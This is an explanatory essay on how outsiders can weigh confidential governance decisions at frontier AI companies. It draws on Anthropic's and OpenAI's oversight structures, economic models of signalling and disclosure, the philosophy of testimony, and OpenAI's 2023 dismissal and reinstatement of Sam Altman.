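# How outsiders should judge AI lab governance decisions made under confidentiality

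## What AI companies decide in private and what outsiders can see

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies decide when a model is safe enough to train, use or sell, often relying on unpublished test results, security assessments and legal advice. The public may learn that a company has held back a model or removed an executive but see little of the reasoning, as when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. A confidential decision, in this sense, is one that the public knows about, or later learns about, while the company withholds some or all of the evidence behind it. An outsider is anyone without access to that evidence, including citizens, journalists, investors and often regulators.

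Outsiders cannot settle such a case by reading the files, but they can find out who had the power to decide and work out how much the company's statements and conduct should change their views.

### Who decides

In 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

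At Anthropic, two people make the final decision on most of these questions. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft a risk report, which is the company's written argument about how dangerous its current models are. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will train or release, and they inform the board afterwards. The board must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

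In that situation a second body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, as a trustee. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic on the design as outside counsel, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* a group of experts that would gain, over time, the power to elect most of the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, the Trust can now elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally.

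It is less clear how much the Trust could do against the founders' wishes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Ordinary shareholders could do little to help, because outside investors can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of a defined block of votes for a year and keep holding it throughout the lawsuit (Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*).

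A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, and the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees safety practices at both. The committee can halt the release of a model, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. Inside the company, a Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. On paper, the committee is a stronger check than anything at Anthropic except the power to replace directors. But it is less independent than it appears, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, lists two exceptions among the 11 directors: Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined in September 2026.

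### What they decide

Release is the most visible decision. Anthropic tells investors that its assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use. Before release, a company judges how dangerous the model is. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it had placed its Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first model to reach it. A model at that level can, with the right tools, find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Executives also decide whether to start or interrupt training. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI paused some of its training and testing as Astra approached the Critical level.

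Other decisions are almost invisible from outside the company. In August 2026 Anthropic's researchers were relying heavily on an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, to write software and automate engineering work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Customers could not have noticed this, and outsiders know about it because Anthropic covered the model in its *Risk Report* (2026).

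Companies also change the rules that guide their decisions. Anthropic's first framework committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could end up setting the pace. Because it published this reason, outsiders can dispute it, which they cannot do for most of the decisions above.

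### The reasons for secrecy

Anthropic lists four grounds for redaction, the removal of material from a document before publication: legal obligations (including export controls, national security restrictions and contracts), intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It says the list is not complete. The public safety ground mostly concerns misuse, because a full account of how a model helped a tester towards a weapon would also help readers who wanted to build one.

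Theft of a model's weights is a related worry. The weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. When Anthropic described its planned security controls in 2024, it kept the description general to avoid helping attackers.

Companies also have legal reasons to keep information private. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, and a company can lose that protection by showing the material to others. Similarly, Anthropic may withhold passages of a private risk report even from its outside reviewers if sharing them would endanger its legal right to keep them confidential, though it expects to do this rarely. Securities law restricts publicity around a share offering. Anthropic announced its proposed offering under Rule 135 of the US Securities Act, which permits a short notice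 of basic facts and little else. Disclosing information that a government has classified can be a crime.

All of these grounds are legitimate, and any of them can also cover something embarrassing.

| Ground | What an outsider can check | What it could also hide |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Whether the detail is already public; whether the company sells access to the same capability | Safeguards that users can easily get round |
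| Theft of weights | Whether the company offers a general description or an outside expert's verdict | Weak security or a past breach |
| Trade secrets | Whether rivals have published the same thing; whether the company releases it once it is stale | Thin or careless testing |
| Legal privilege | Whether the company discloses the underlying facts, which privilege does not cover | The unwelcome result of an internal inquiry |
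| Staff privacy | Whether the company will give totals or anonymous accounts | Misconduct by someone senior |
| Securities law | What the rule forbids and when the restriction ends | Poor results or an incident |
| Classification | Very little; officials and legislators with clearance can look | An unpopular contract or a failure |

Securities law is the easiest reason for confidentiality to test, because the rules are public and the restrictions on publicity around an offering expire. Classification is the hardest. For most of the other reasons, it helps to ask for less detail. Not For Private Gain, for instance, calls on OpenAI to reveal whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. A yes or no would reveal nothing about the contract's terms, so a company could hardly cite military secrecy for refusing to answer.

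Someone who has read a withheld passage can tell other outsiders how much it matters. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Under its own policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to judge whether its redactions are reasonable.

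Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a report only when two conditions are met. Anthropic must have concluded that a model covered by the report has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, and the public version must be so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. Any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that the redactions are this heavy and so trigger the review. The Trust can also request one at any time.

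### Motive, merits and process

People who argue about a confidential decision are often asking different questions. Someone who doubts that safety was the real reason is asking about motive. A researcher who accepts the motive but thinks the company misread its own tests is asking about the merits, meaning whether the decision was right given the evidence the company held. A shareholder who complains that two executives settled the matter alone is asking whether the process was sound. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others, because a company can withhold a model out of sincere fear and be wrong about the danger, or delay one for commercial reasons and turn out to have been prudent.

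Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI, that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that it had met no pushback. His testimony is decent evidence that the committee has used its power and that the company has complied, but it is almost no help in judging whether the committee's decisions were right. As Not For Private Gain notes, the public lacks details about when and why the committee acted, so outsiders can't tell whether two delays were too many or far too few.

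Process is generally the easiest of the three to examine, because companies publish their policies and file their charters. Sharma proposes checking who can impose a delay over the chief executive's objection, whether the company could withstand a 90-day delay, and what happens to managers who go ahead anyway. Anthropic promises that a third party will review about once a year whether it followed its main procedures. It specifies that the reviewers will assess compliance, not outcomes, so a clean result would not show whether the company's decisions were good.

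Someone can judge the merits of a decision only by seeing the evidence the company had at the time. Later outcomes are a poor substitute, because a model that proves harmless may have looked dangerous on the tests available. The company's motive is even harder to judge, because a reviewer can't determine it from the test results, even with full access to them. Outsiders have to infer it from what the company says and does.

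### How much words and actions should count

Outsiders can judge how much a public statement reveals about a private decision by using the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a company withholds a model and cites safety, and an outsider initially gives a 40% chance that safety is the real motive. Suppose the company would cite safety 90% of the time if that motive were real and 60% of the time if it were not, since safety is a flattering reason to give. Out of 100 such cases, safety would be the real motive in 40, and the company would cite it in 36 of those. It would also cite safety in 36 of the other 60 cases. The statement should therefore raise the outsider's estimate only from 40% to 50%.

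Now suppose the company also does something that it would do 90% of the time if sincere and 20% of the time if not. Starting again from 40%, the sincere cases produce the action 36 times and the insincere ones 12 times, so belief rises to 36 out of 48, or 75%. The same sums are quicker in odds, where the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

- statement: 2:3 × (0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5) gives 1:1, or 50%
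- action: 2:3 × (0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5) gives 3:1, or 75%

Multiplying by both ratios gives about 82%, but this is valid only if the statement and the action are independent evidence. They rarely are, because a company that makes a sacrifice for safety almost always announces it.

The inputs are guesses, but writing them down shows where two people disagree. A cynic who thinks any company would cite safety 90% of the time, whatever its motive, has a likelihood ratio of 1 for that statement and should not update on it. The same cynic could still accept that the company's action is informative. If they started with a 10% probability that the motive was safety, a ratio of 4.5 for the action would raise it to 33%.

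Economists call the statement in this example cheap talk, meaning a statement the speaker can make about as easily when it is false as when it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) showed that listeners can still learn from such statements, and can learn more the closer the speaker's interests are to their own. To apply the paper's model to an AI company, suppose an AI system's risk lies anywhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely beforehand. Outsiders want their response to match the risk, while the company always wants it 0.1 lower. For each side, the harm grows with the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wants.

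The company can then credibly convey only whether the risk is below or above 0.7. Outsiders who hear "below" respond at 0.35, the middle of that range, and those who hear "above" respond at 0.85. At a risk of exactly 0.7, the company would like a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by choosing one message over the other. If it tried to be more precise, it would be tempted to understate the risk. An honest assurance that risk is "low" can therefore mean any level up to 0.7. Once the gap between the responses the two sides prefer reaches 0.25, the company's messages convey no information.

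A costly signal is an action that is much easier for someone whose claim is true than for someone whose claim is false. The idea comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which considers employers who cannot observe an applicant's ability. If able people find education easier, there can be a level of schooling that only they think is worth the effort. A diploma then distinguishes them from other applicants, even if the schooling taught them nothing useful.

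The expense of a decision does not by itself show that a company is sincere about safety. A company that delays a model while it waits for chips loses nothing extra by the delay, whether or not it is sincere. A delay that loses revenue is better evidence, because a company that cares about the risk gets something it values in return. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and critics expect the listing to test its commitment to safety, according to *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026).

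Claims in a share prospectus are stronger evidence than ordinary public statements but weaker evidence than actions. Investors can sue over a material falsehood in a prospectus, so lying there is riskier than lying in a blog post. Liability does less to prevent misleading emphasis. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, a slant one would expect in a document written for people buying shares.

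Letting outsiders check the evidence comes closest to Spence's condition, because a company has more to lose from opening its files if they contradict its public claims. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models from inside the company. Outsiders should weigh this announcement by what the assessors may see and publish, since even a company with something to hide could allow a tightly limited visit at little risk.

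## When to believe someone who cannot show the evidence

Before deciding how far to believe a company, an outsider has to judge how reliable it is on the subject. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about where that judgement can come from. They use "testimony" to mean any statement that someone offers as a source of belief, spoken or written, sworn or not, which includes both a press release and a stranger's directions to a hotel.

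### Whether trust needs a reason

David Hume thought people rely on testimony because they find that what others tell them is usually true, and infer that the next report is probably true as well. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes him saying that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. His view is known as reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists think a hearer may believe a speaker only if the hearer has positive reasons to think the speaker reliable and no unanswered reason for doubt. The positive reasons cannot themselves rest on more testimony.

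Thomas Reid, writing in the same century, held that a hearer may believe a statement without first checking the speaker, as long as nothing counts against it. He thought people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that they have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* explains that the modern philosopher C. A. J. Coady took Reid's side and treated testimony as a basic source of knowledge, much like perception or memory. Coady argued that Hume's test would leave people knowing almost nothing. Nobody has personally checked enough history, medicine and biology to establish that testimony on these subjects is reliable, and someone who checks Alice's word by asking Bill then has to check Bill's.

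Elizabeth Fricker avoids this problem by defending a narrower form of reductionism, in which a hearer needs grounds for trusting a particular speaker on a particular subject and occasion. She thinks it makes little sense to ask whether testimony in general is reliable, since the same friends may be excellent authorities on their own taste in music and poor ones on politics. Without her requirement, she argues, readers would be entitled to believe an anonymous blogger just because they had no reason to doubt the post. Her critics reply that a tourist who asks a stranger for directions seems entitled to believe the answer, despite knowing nothing about the stranger. Some critics also cite psychological evidence that people are poor at spotting false statements, which would mean that hearers rarely have the grounds Fricker requires. Other researchers dispute that evidence.

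The two views differ less when the speaker has a large stake in being believed. An AI company gains a good deal if people believe its model is safe, unlike a stranger giving a tourist directions, who gains nothing by lying. Fricker's hearer needs a reason to think that this company reports accurately on safety even when the truth would hurt it, and its honesty about prices or release dates is not such a reason. Reid's hearer starts from trust, but the company's stake is a reason for doubt, so this hearer also needs a further reason to believe it.

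Followers of Reid and Fricker still differ over admissions. If a company says that its safeguards failed, a follower of Reid can generally accept the statement, because the company has an interest in denying it. A follower of Fricker would first ask whether the admission really hurts the company. That is a fair question in this industry, where a warning that a model is dangerously capable can also work as an advertisement.

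A default of trust does not help when a company and its critic contradict each other, because the hearer would start out entitled to believe both. Goldman makes this point in *Experts* (2001) and concludes that the hearer must learn something about the speakers.

### Depending on experts

John Hardwig argued in the 1980s that a layperson who relies on an expert does so blindly, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons and usually could not assess them. He still thought people could gain knowledge this way. Goldman accepts that the layperson lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion, but points out that the layperson may have other reasons for thinking the expert's are good. He gives the example of someone sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed while a bystander describes the passing traffic. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions until they open their eyes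 and see that the bystander is wearing a blindfold. They now know much more about how far to trust the bystander, without having learned anything about the traffic.

Confidentiality adds a barrier that Hardwig and Goldman did not have in mind. Their layperson can often hear the evidence but cannot assess it, whereas an outside specialist in AI safety could assess a company's test results but is not allowed to see them. The specialist can still judge better than other outsiders whether the kind of test the company describes could support its conclusion.

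Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts:

- the arguments each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by other experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Secrecy does the most damage to what outsiders can learn from the arguments. Goldman distinguishes two ways of learning from them. A novice may accept the premises and see that they support the conclusion, which is impossible if the company withholds the premises. Or a novice may watch the debate and notice that one side keeps answering objections while the other has no reply. This takes no special knowledge, and Goldman thinks it is a fair sign of expertise, though he warns that polish and quickness can mislead. It works badly when one side is bound by confidentiality. Outsiders cannot tell whether a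 company has an excellent rebuttal that it cannot publish or no rebuttal at all, and a company without one can hint that it has one.

Even when the evidence is confidential, outsiders can usually find out who runs a company's safety team, who sits on its oversight committee, what credentials they have and what other researchers think of them. This helps show that the decision-makers were competent, but it is weak evidence about any one decision, because competent people can be under pressure or have poor data. Goldman adds that credentials ultimately rest on agreement with whoever awards them, so checking them will not catch an error that a whole field shares.

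The speaker's interests are the easiest of the five to examine, because share ownership, funding and employment are often on record. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap might reflect which drugs each group chose to study, but it is large enough that readers should want to know who funded a study.

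Goldman advises novices to prefer the unbiased expert, but there may not be one. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what a novice should do when every expert may have a stake, or when the novice cannot tell which of them do. Disputes about AI companies are often like this. A rival gains if the company looks reckless, a campaigner may need donations, and an evaluator may hope the company will invite it back. An interest is a reason to discount a statement, but it does not show that the statement is false. If everyone involved has an interest, the outsider has to work out what each of them would gain from being believed, and give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest.

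Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can assess the prediction today, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to check it. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must have some special way of knowing, even if novices never learn what it is.

Many confidential decisions are never followed by an event that shows whether they were right. If a company withholds a model, the model harms nobody, whether or not it was dangerous. The company may also choose which past decisions to disclose, and it will tend to choose the ones that look wise. Outsiders can still check smaller matters, such as whether the company published a promised report on time, or whether its private assurances matched documents that later came out in court. A good record on these matters shows that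 the company is careful with facts, but it is weaker evidence that the company judges danger well.

Philosophers dispute how much this whole approach can achieve. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling a technical question for themselves, but doubts that his alternative reliably leads them to better-justified judgements. Goldman claims only that it sometimes can.

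### Why ten voices may count as one

The remaining item on Goldman's list is agreement from others. Outsiders seem well able to use it even when the evidence is secret, since anyone can count how many people support a claim, but its value depends on how each supporter came to believe the claim.

Suppose an anonymous employee says that a model failed a safety test. An outsider thinks such a report would appear 60% of the time if the model had failed and 20% of the time if it had not, a likelihood ratio of 3. Starting from odds of 1:3, or 25%, the outsider moves to 1:1, or 50%. Now a second person makes the same claim. According to Goldman's analysis, the second voice has this likelihood ratio:

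(chance that the second person agrees with the first, if the claim is true) ÷ (chance that the second person agrees with the first, if it is false)

If the second person is another employee who saw the results separately, the ratio might again be 3, and belief rises to 75%. If the second person reposts whatever the first one writes, they would agree just as often if the claim were false, so the ratio is 1 and belief stays at 50%. Belief also stays at 50% if one person, or even nine, repost only 40% of what they read, as long as the figure is 40% for true and false claims alike.

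In practice, ten people repeating a claim may be slightly better evidence than one, because people don't pass on some stories that sound absurd. But they tend to reject the same stories, so the tenth person to repeat a claim adds almost no evidence beyond what the second provided.

Goldman describes two ways a second believer can make a claim more credible. The believer can reach the claim completely independently, as another eyewitness does, or can start from the first person's account, look hard for ways it could be wrong and find none. A reporter who asks for documents takes the second approach, as does an outside evaluator who works through a company's own test results. The evaluator would catch bad reasoning, but would repeat any mistake in the data the company supplied.

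The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice with no evidence either way could assume that experts are independent and side with the majority. Goldman disagreed, because people in one field often take their views from the same few colleagues. For the same reason, he thinks a small group of reliable and independent experts can outweigh a larger group that follows its leaders. An open letter with a thousand signatures is good evidence of what the signatories want, but if they all relied on the same published account, it is weak evidence that the account is true.

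### What silence means

Often the company says nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that under certain conditions a listener should then assume the worst.

Imagine many companies whose scores for safety work are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score and wants outsiders to think well of it. It can prove its score at no cost or stay silent, but it cannot lie. If outsiders assumed that a silent company was average, at 50, every company above 50 would publish its score. The silent ones would then range from 0 to 50 and average 25. Once outsiders realised this, every company above 25 would publish too, and the average score of the silent companies would fall to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling,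 continues until only a company at 0 has no reason to publish.

Companies keep quiet about good results as well as bad ones. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) explains this by assuming that publishing hurts a company, for example by helping its competitors. Suppose companies' results are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing takes away 10 points. A company at 20 that publishes ends up with 10. If outsiders rate silent companies at 10, it does equally well by staying quiet. Companies below 20 therefore stay silent, and their average is indeed 10. If publishing takes away 50 points, no company gains by it, and outsiders learn nothing from a company's silence.

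Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), considered investors who cannot tell whether a manager has any information to disclose. The same reasoning applies if the company has the information but may not be free to release it. Suppose that law or contract binds 30% of companies to silence, whatever their quality, and outsiders cannot tell which ones. Take 1,000 companies:

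- The 300 that must stay silent average 50.
- Of the 700 that are free to speak, those below about 35 stay silent. There are about 248 of them, and they average just under 18.
- Together the 548 silent companies average about 35.

The answer has to be consistent with itself, because a free company stays silent only if its score is below what outsiders infer from silence. If *t* is that score as a fraction of 100, then

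0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × *t* × (*t* ÷ 2) = *t* × (0.3 + 0.7*t*)

which gives *t* ≈ 0.354. No other reading works. If outsiders took silence to mean 0, every free company would publish, and the silent ones would be the 300 that had no choice, with an average of 50. If outsiders took it to mean 50, every free company below 50 would hide, and the silent ones would average about 37.

The reading changes with the share of companies that cannot speak:

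| Share bound to silence | Score to infer from silence | Share of silent companies that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | All |
| 1% | 9 | 90% |
| 10% | 24 | 68% |
| 30% | 35 | 45% |
| 60% | 44 | 23% |
| 100% | 50 | None |

If even a few companies really cannot speak, many that could speak can stay silent and be mistaken for them. The inferred score is also only an average. In the 30% case, about a third of the silent companies score above 35, so outsiders have reason to be suspicious but not enough to reach a conclusion about any one company.

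An AI company can be silent on one question while it talks freely about others, so outsiders should apply this reasoning to each question separately. If a company's safety framework names five tests and its report gives results for three, outsiders should ask about the other two. The example also assumes that the duty of silence is unrelated to quality. A company can bind itself by signing a confidentiality agreement or by asking lawyers to run an inquiry, and it has more reason to do so when it expects bad news. If that is common, silence should count for less than 35.

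A company that cannot discuss its evidence can usually say why. Naming a law or contract is easy and reveals little, so the unravelling argument, that withholding information suggests it is unfavourable, applies more strongly to the reason for silence than to the evidence itself. Outsiders should be more suspicious of a company that will not explain its silence than of one that gives a reason they can check.

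People tend to be too trusting when others withhold information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple laboratory game in which some participants decided whether to disclose private information to others, who then acted on what they had or hadn't been told. The informed participants disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they received repeated feedback. Those who withheld information were, on average, right about how the others would react, so withholding it was a sensible strategy.

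Feedback of that kind is rare in confidential decisions, where the truth may come out years later or not at all. An article on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand silence. People who follow AI companies closely may instead need advice to read less into it, since a committed critic can easily treat every redaction as an admission of wrongdoing.

### Arguments about openness

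Several philosophers have argued that requiring companies to publish more can make matters worse, although it is the obvious remedy when their silence is so hard to interpret.

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her BBC Reith Lectures, Onora O'Neill (2002) argues that no system of checks can remove the need for trust, because somebody has to trust the auditors. She also thinks that checks often distort the work. Schools ranked by exam passes have a reason to choose easier exams, and hospitals that have to shorten waiting lists have a reason to favour whatever procedures shorten them fastest. In *Trust and Transparency*, she accepts that transparency destroys secrecy but doubts that it limits deception, since people can publish misleading material as easily as they can withhold the truth.

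Onora O'Neill recommends "intelligent trust", which means trusting people who deserve it and refusing to trust those who don't. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, she describes this as a matter of judgement and says that opinion polls about trust don't help people make that judgement. Behaviour can be a better guide than polls, but only if people have a choice. Someone who distrusts tap water can buy bottled water, but nobody can opt out of a public harm. Similarly, the popularity of a company's chatbot may show that customers trust the product, but it reveals very little about whether they trust the company to decide when a new model is too dangerous to train.

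O'Neill's advice is hard to follow because an outsider who wants to trust a company intelligently needs evidence of its honesty and competence, and the company controls much of that evidence. Her main examples are also teachers, nurses and police officers struggling with targets that others have set. Their position is different from that of executives who write their own safety rules and own shares in the company.

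Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks O'Neill understates the damage. She worried that experts would invent reasons for public consumption. Nguyen argues that experts may also change what they do, because many of their real reasons depend on training and experience that the public lacks. One of the examples concerns the US National Endowment for the Arts, which members of Congress criticised for funding plays that sold few tickets. Under such pressure, officials could do any of three things:

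- choose plays on artistic grounds and make up a commercial reason afterwards
- choose on artistic grounds, but only among plays that will sell
- start choosing plays because they will sell

Each does more harm to the officials' expertise than the one before. Nguyen also describes how the US government, in its reports on sex trafficking, judges countries' efforts by counting arrests and convictions. A country that cuts trafficking by reducing poverty will convict fewer traffickers, so its efforts will appear to be failing.

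The same could happen at an AI company under pressure to justify every decision with a published test score. Its staff might train models to do well on the test. They might also release a model that worried an experienced researcher, because the researcher could not point to a failed test to defend a delay.

Much of what AI companies withhold, such as test results, incident logs and security reviews, is already written down and doesn't depend on trained intuition, so specialists outside the company could read it. Nguyen accepts that scrutiny is appropriate where power is concentrated and corruption is likely, which describes the industry fairly well. In other cases, Nguyen prefers oversight by experts to oversight by the public, but concedes that the public then has to trust the overseers, whose expertise may not quite cover the work they are checking.

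Stephen John, in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018), objects to simple openness on different grounds. He argues that many people have a false picture of how good science works, so when they see the private quarrels and judgement calls it involves, they may lose trust in scientists who deserve it. His main example is the publication of climate researchers' stolen emails in 2009. People could likewise lose trust in an AI company over a leaked internal argument, even though a safety team that never disagreed would be more worrying than one that did.

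John's argument depends on the scientists being trustworthy, but outsiders to an AI company are still trying to find out whether its people are. A careless company could use the argument as easily as a careful one. It also seems possible to correct the false picture instead of hiding the facts that clash with it. In *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, Metzen suggests that part of the difficulty is that people use "transparency" to mean different things: releasing information, releasing it in a form the public can use, or also giving people a way to criticise it. Each can backfire in a different way. A company that posts a 200-page technical report has met the first demand, perhaps without addressing the other two.

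### Debating the secret without revealing it

*Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson, 1999) proposes that a government may keep something secret only if the public can debate that decision. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* describes this principle as "second order publicity about first order secrecy" and distinguishes it from the more familiar argument that a secret is justified if it is necessary. For example, a city can openly discuss whether its police should use unmarked cars without publishing the number plates.

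Immanuel Kant proposed a related test, under which a policy is wrong if it could not survive being made public. His test is hypothetical, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so it may leave room for actual secrecy. An executive could apply it alone and pass. Thompson's rule is harder to satisfy because other people must be able to take part.

Under the rule, an AI company would have to say what kind of material it is withholding, on what grounds, who decided, and when the restriction will end. Outsiders could then argue whether those grounds are good enough. Almost none of this information would help a rival or a weapon-maker.

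One objection is that some secrets work only if nobody knows they exist. The public cannot debate whether a company should conceal an unreleased model it has never heard of. A partial answer is to debate general rules in advance, such as whether companies should have to disclose every model they use heavily for their own research. It is also unclear who would hold the debate. Citizens can vote out a government that keeps too many secrets, but most people affected by an AI company's decisions have no vote in it, so legislators would have to act for them.

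Rules agreed in advance may also weaken under pressure. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska considers the view that a government may override accountability once a threat passes some threshold. Each unforeseen threat becomes a reason to lower the threshold, she argues, until little of the rule remains. Her example is the British government's refusal to release Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The government used a veto meant for exceptional circumstances, and the Information Commissioner observed that requests for important minutes would, by definition, count as exceptional. Anthropic's list of grounds for redaction has the same weakness, because the company says the list is incomplete and can always add to it.

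Mokrosinska concludes that necessity cannot justify state secrecy in advance. At most, a community may look back and find no reason to regret what its officials did, and even then the act remains unjustified. The community can make that judgment only if the state eventually opens the files. Critics of a company could therefore ask it to name a date for disclosure, which it can do even when it can reveal nothing else.

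Only someone who has read a deleted paragraph can confirm that it belongs in the category the company assigned it to. Public debate about the categories can't establish this, and neither can a promise of later disclosure. A company could win the argument that weapons information should stay secret, then file an embarrassing test result under that heading. The person who has read the paragraph is most credible when the company neither employs them nor decides what they may say.

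## OpenAI's dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that governs OpenAI removed Sam Altman as chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced that the directors had concluded after a "deliberative review process" that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this made it harder for them to do their job. The directors gave no example and published no evidence.

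Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. All except Sutskever were independent of the company and held no equity in it. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and said they expected a "seamless transition".

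Greg Brockman quit the same day. The board had removed him as OpenAI's chairman but wanted him to stay on as president. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three more departures. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, signalled that Microsoft would take a bigger part in OpenAI's governance. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023) quotes him as saying that "surprises are bad".

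On the Sunday, the directors replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear. They also issued a second statement, which said Altman's lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" (quoted in Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*), but again they gave no example. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, where Nadella had offered them all jobs.

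By 21 November Altman was set to return to OpenAI, and Microsoft (2023) published his thanks for Nadella's support. OpenAI confirmed that the new board consisted of the software executive Bret Taylor as chair, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo.

### The explanations people offered

Outsiders filled the gap with theories of their own. Most fell into one of five groups, and each implied something about what would come out later:

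- Altman had misled the board, as the directors said. Several people should then be able to describe separate episodes, and the deception should have been aimed at the directors.
- The directors had learned of a dangerous breakthrough, as in the rumour about a system known as Q*. Someone should eventually name the system and explain what the board did about it.
- They wanted OpenAI to release products more slowly. Records should show arguments about launch dates.
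- Altman had committed some financial or personal wrongdoing. A new board that saw the evidence would probably not keep him.
- Colleagues had taken a chance to get rid of him. Evidence should emerge that they had wanted him gone well before November.

These explanations can overlap, since a chief executive might mislead a board about a product launch, and a colleague who wants him out might have good reason. Nobody outside the company could tell that week whether the directors were right, but there were some grounds for thinking they believed what they said. A board that dislikes a chief executive's strategy can thank him and announce a change of direction. Accusing him of dishonesty invites a lawsuit and a public fight, so directors have little reason to do it unless they mean it.

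### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. On 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced that the review was complete, that the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and that Altman would rejoin the board. The announcement included a short summary of the findings.

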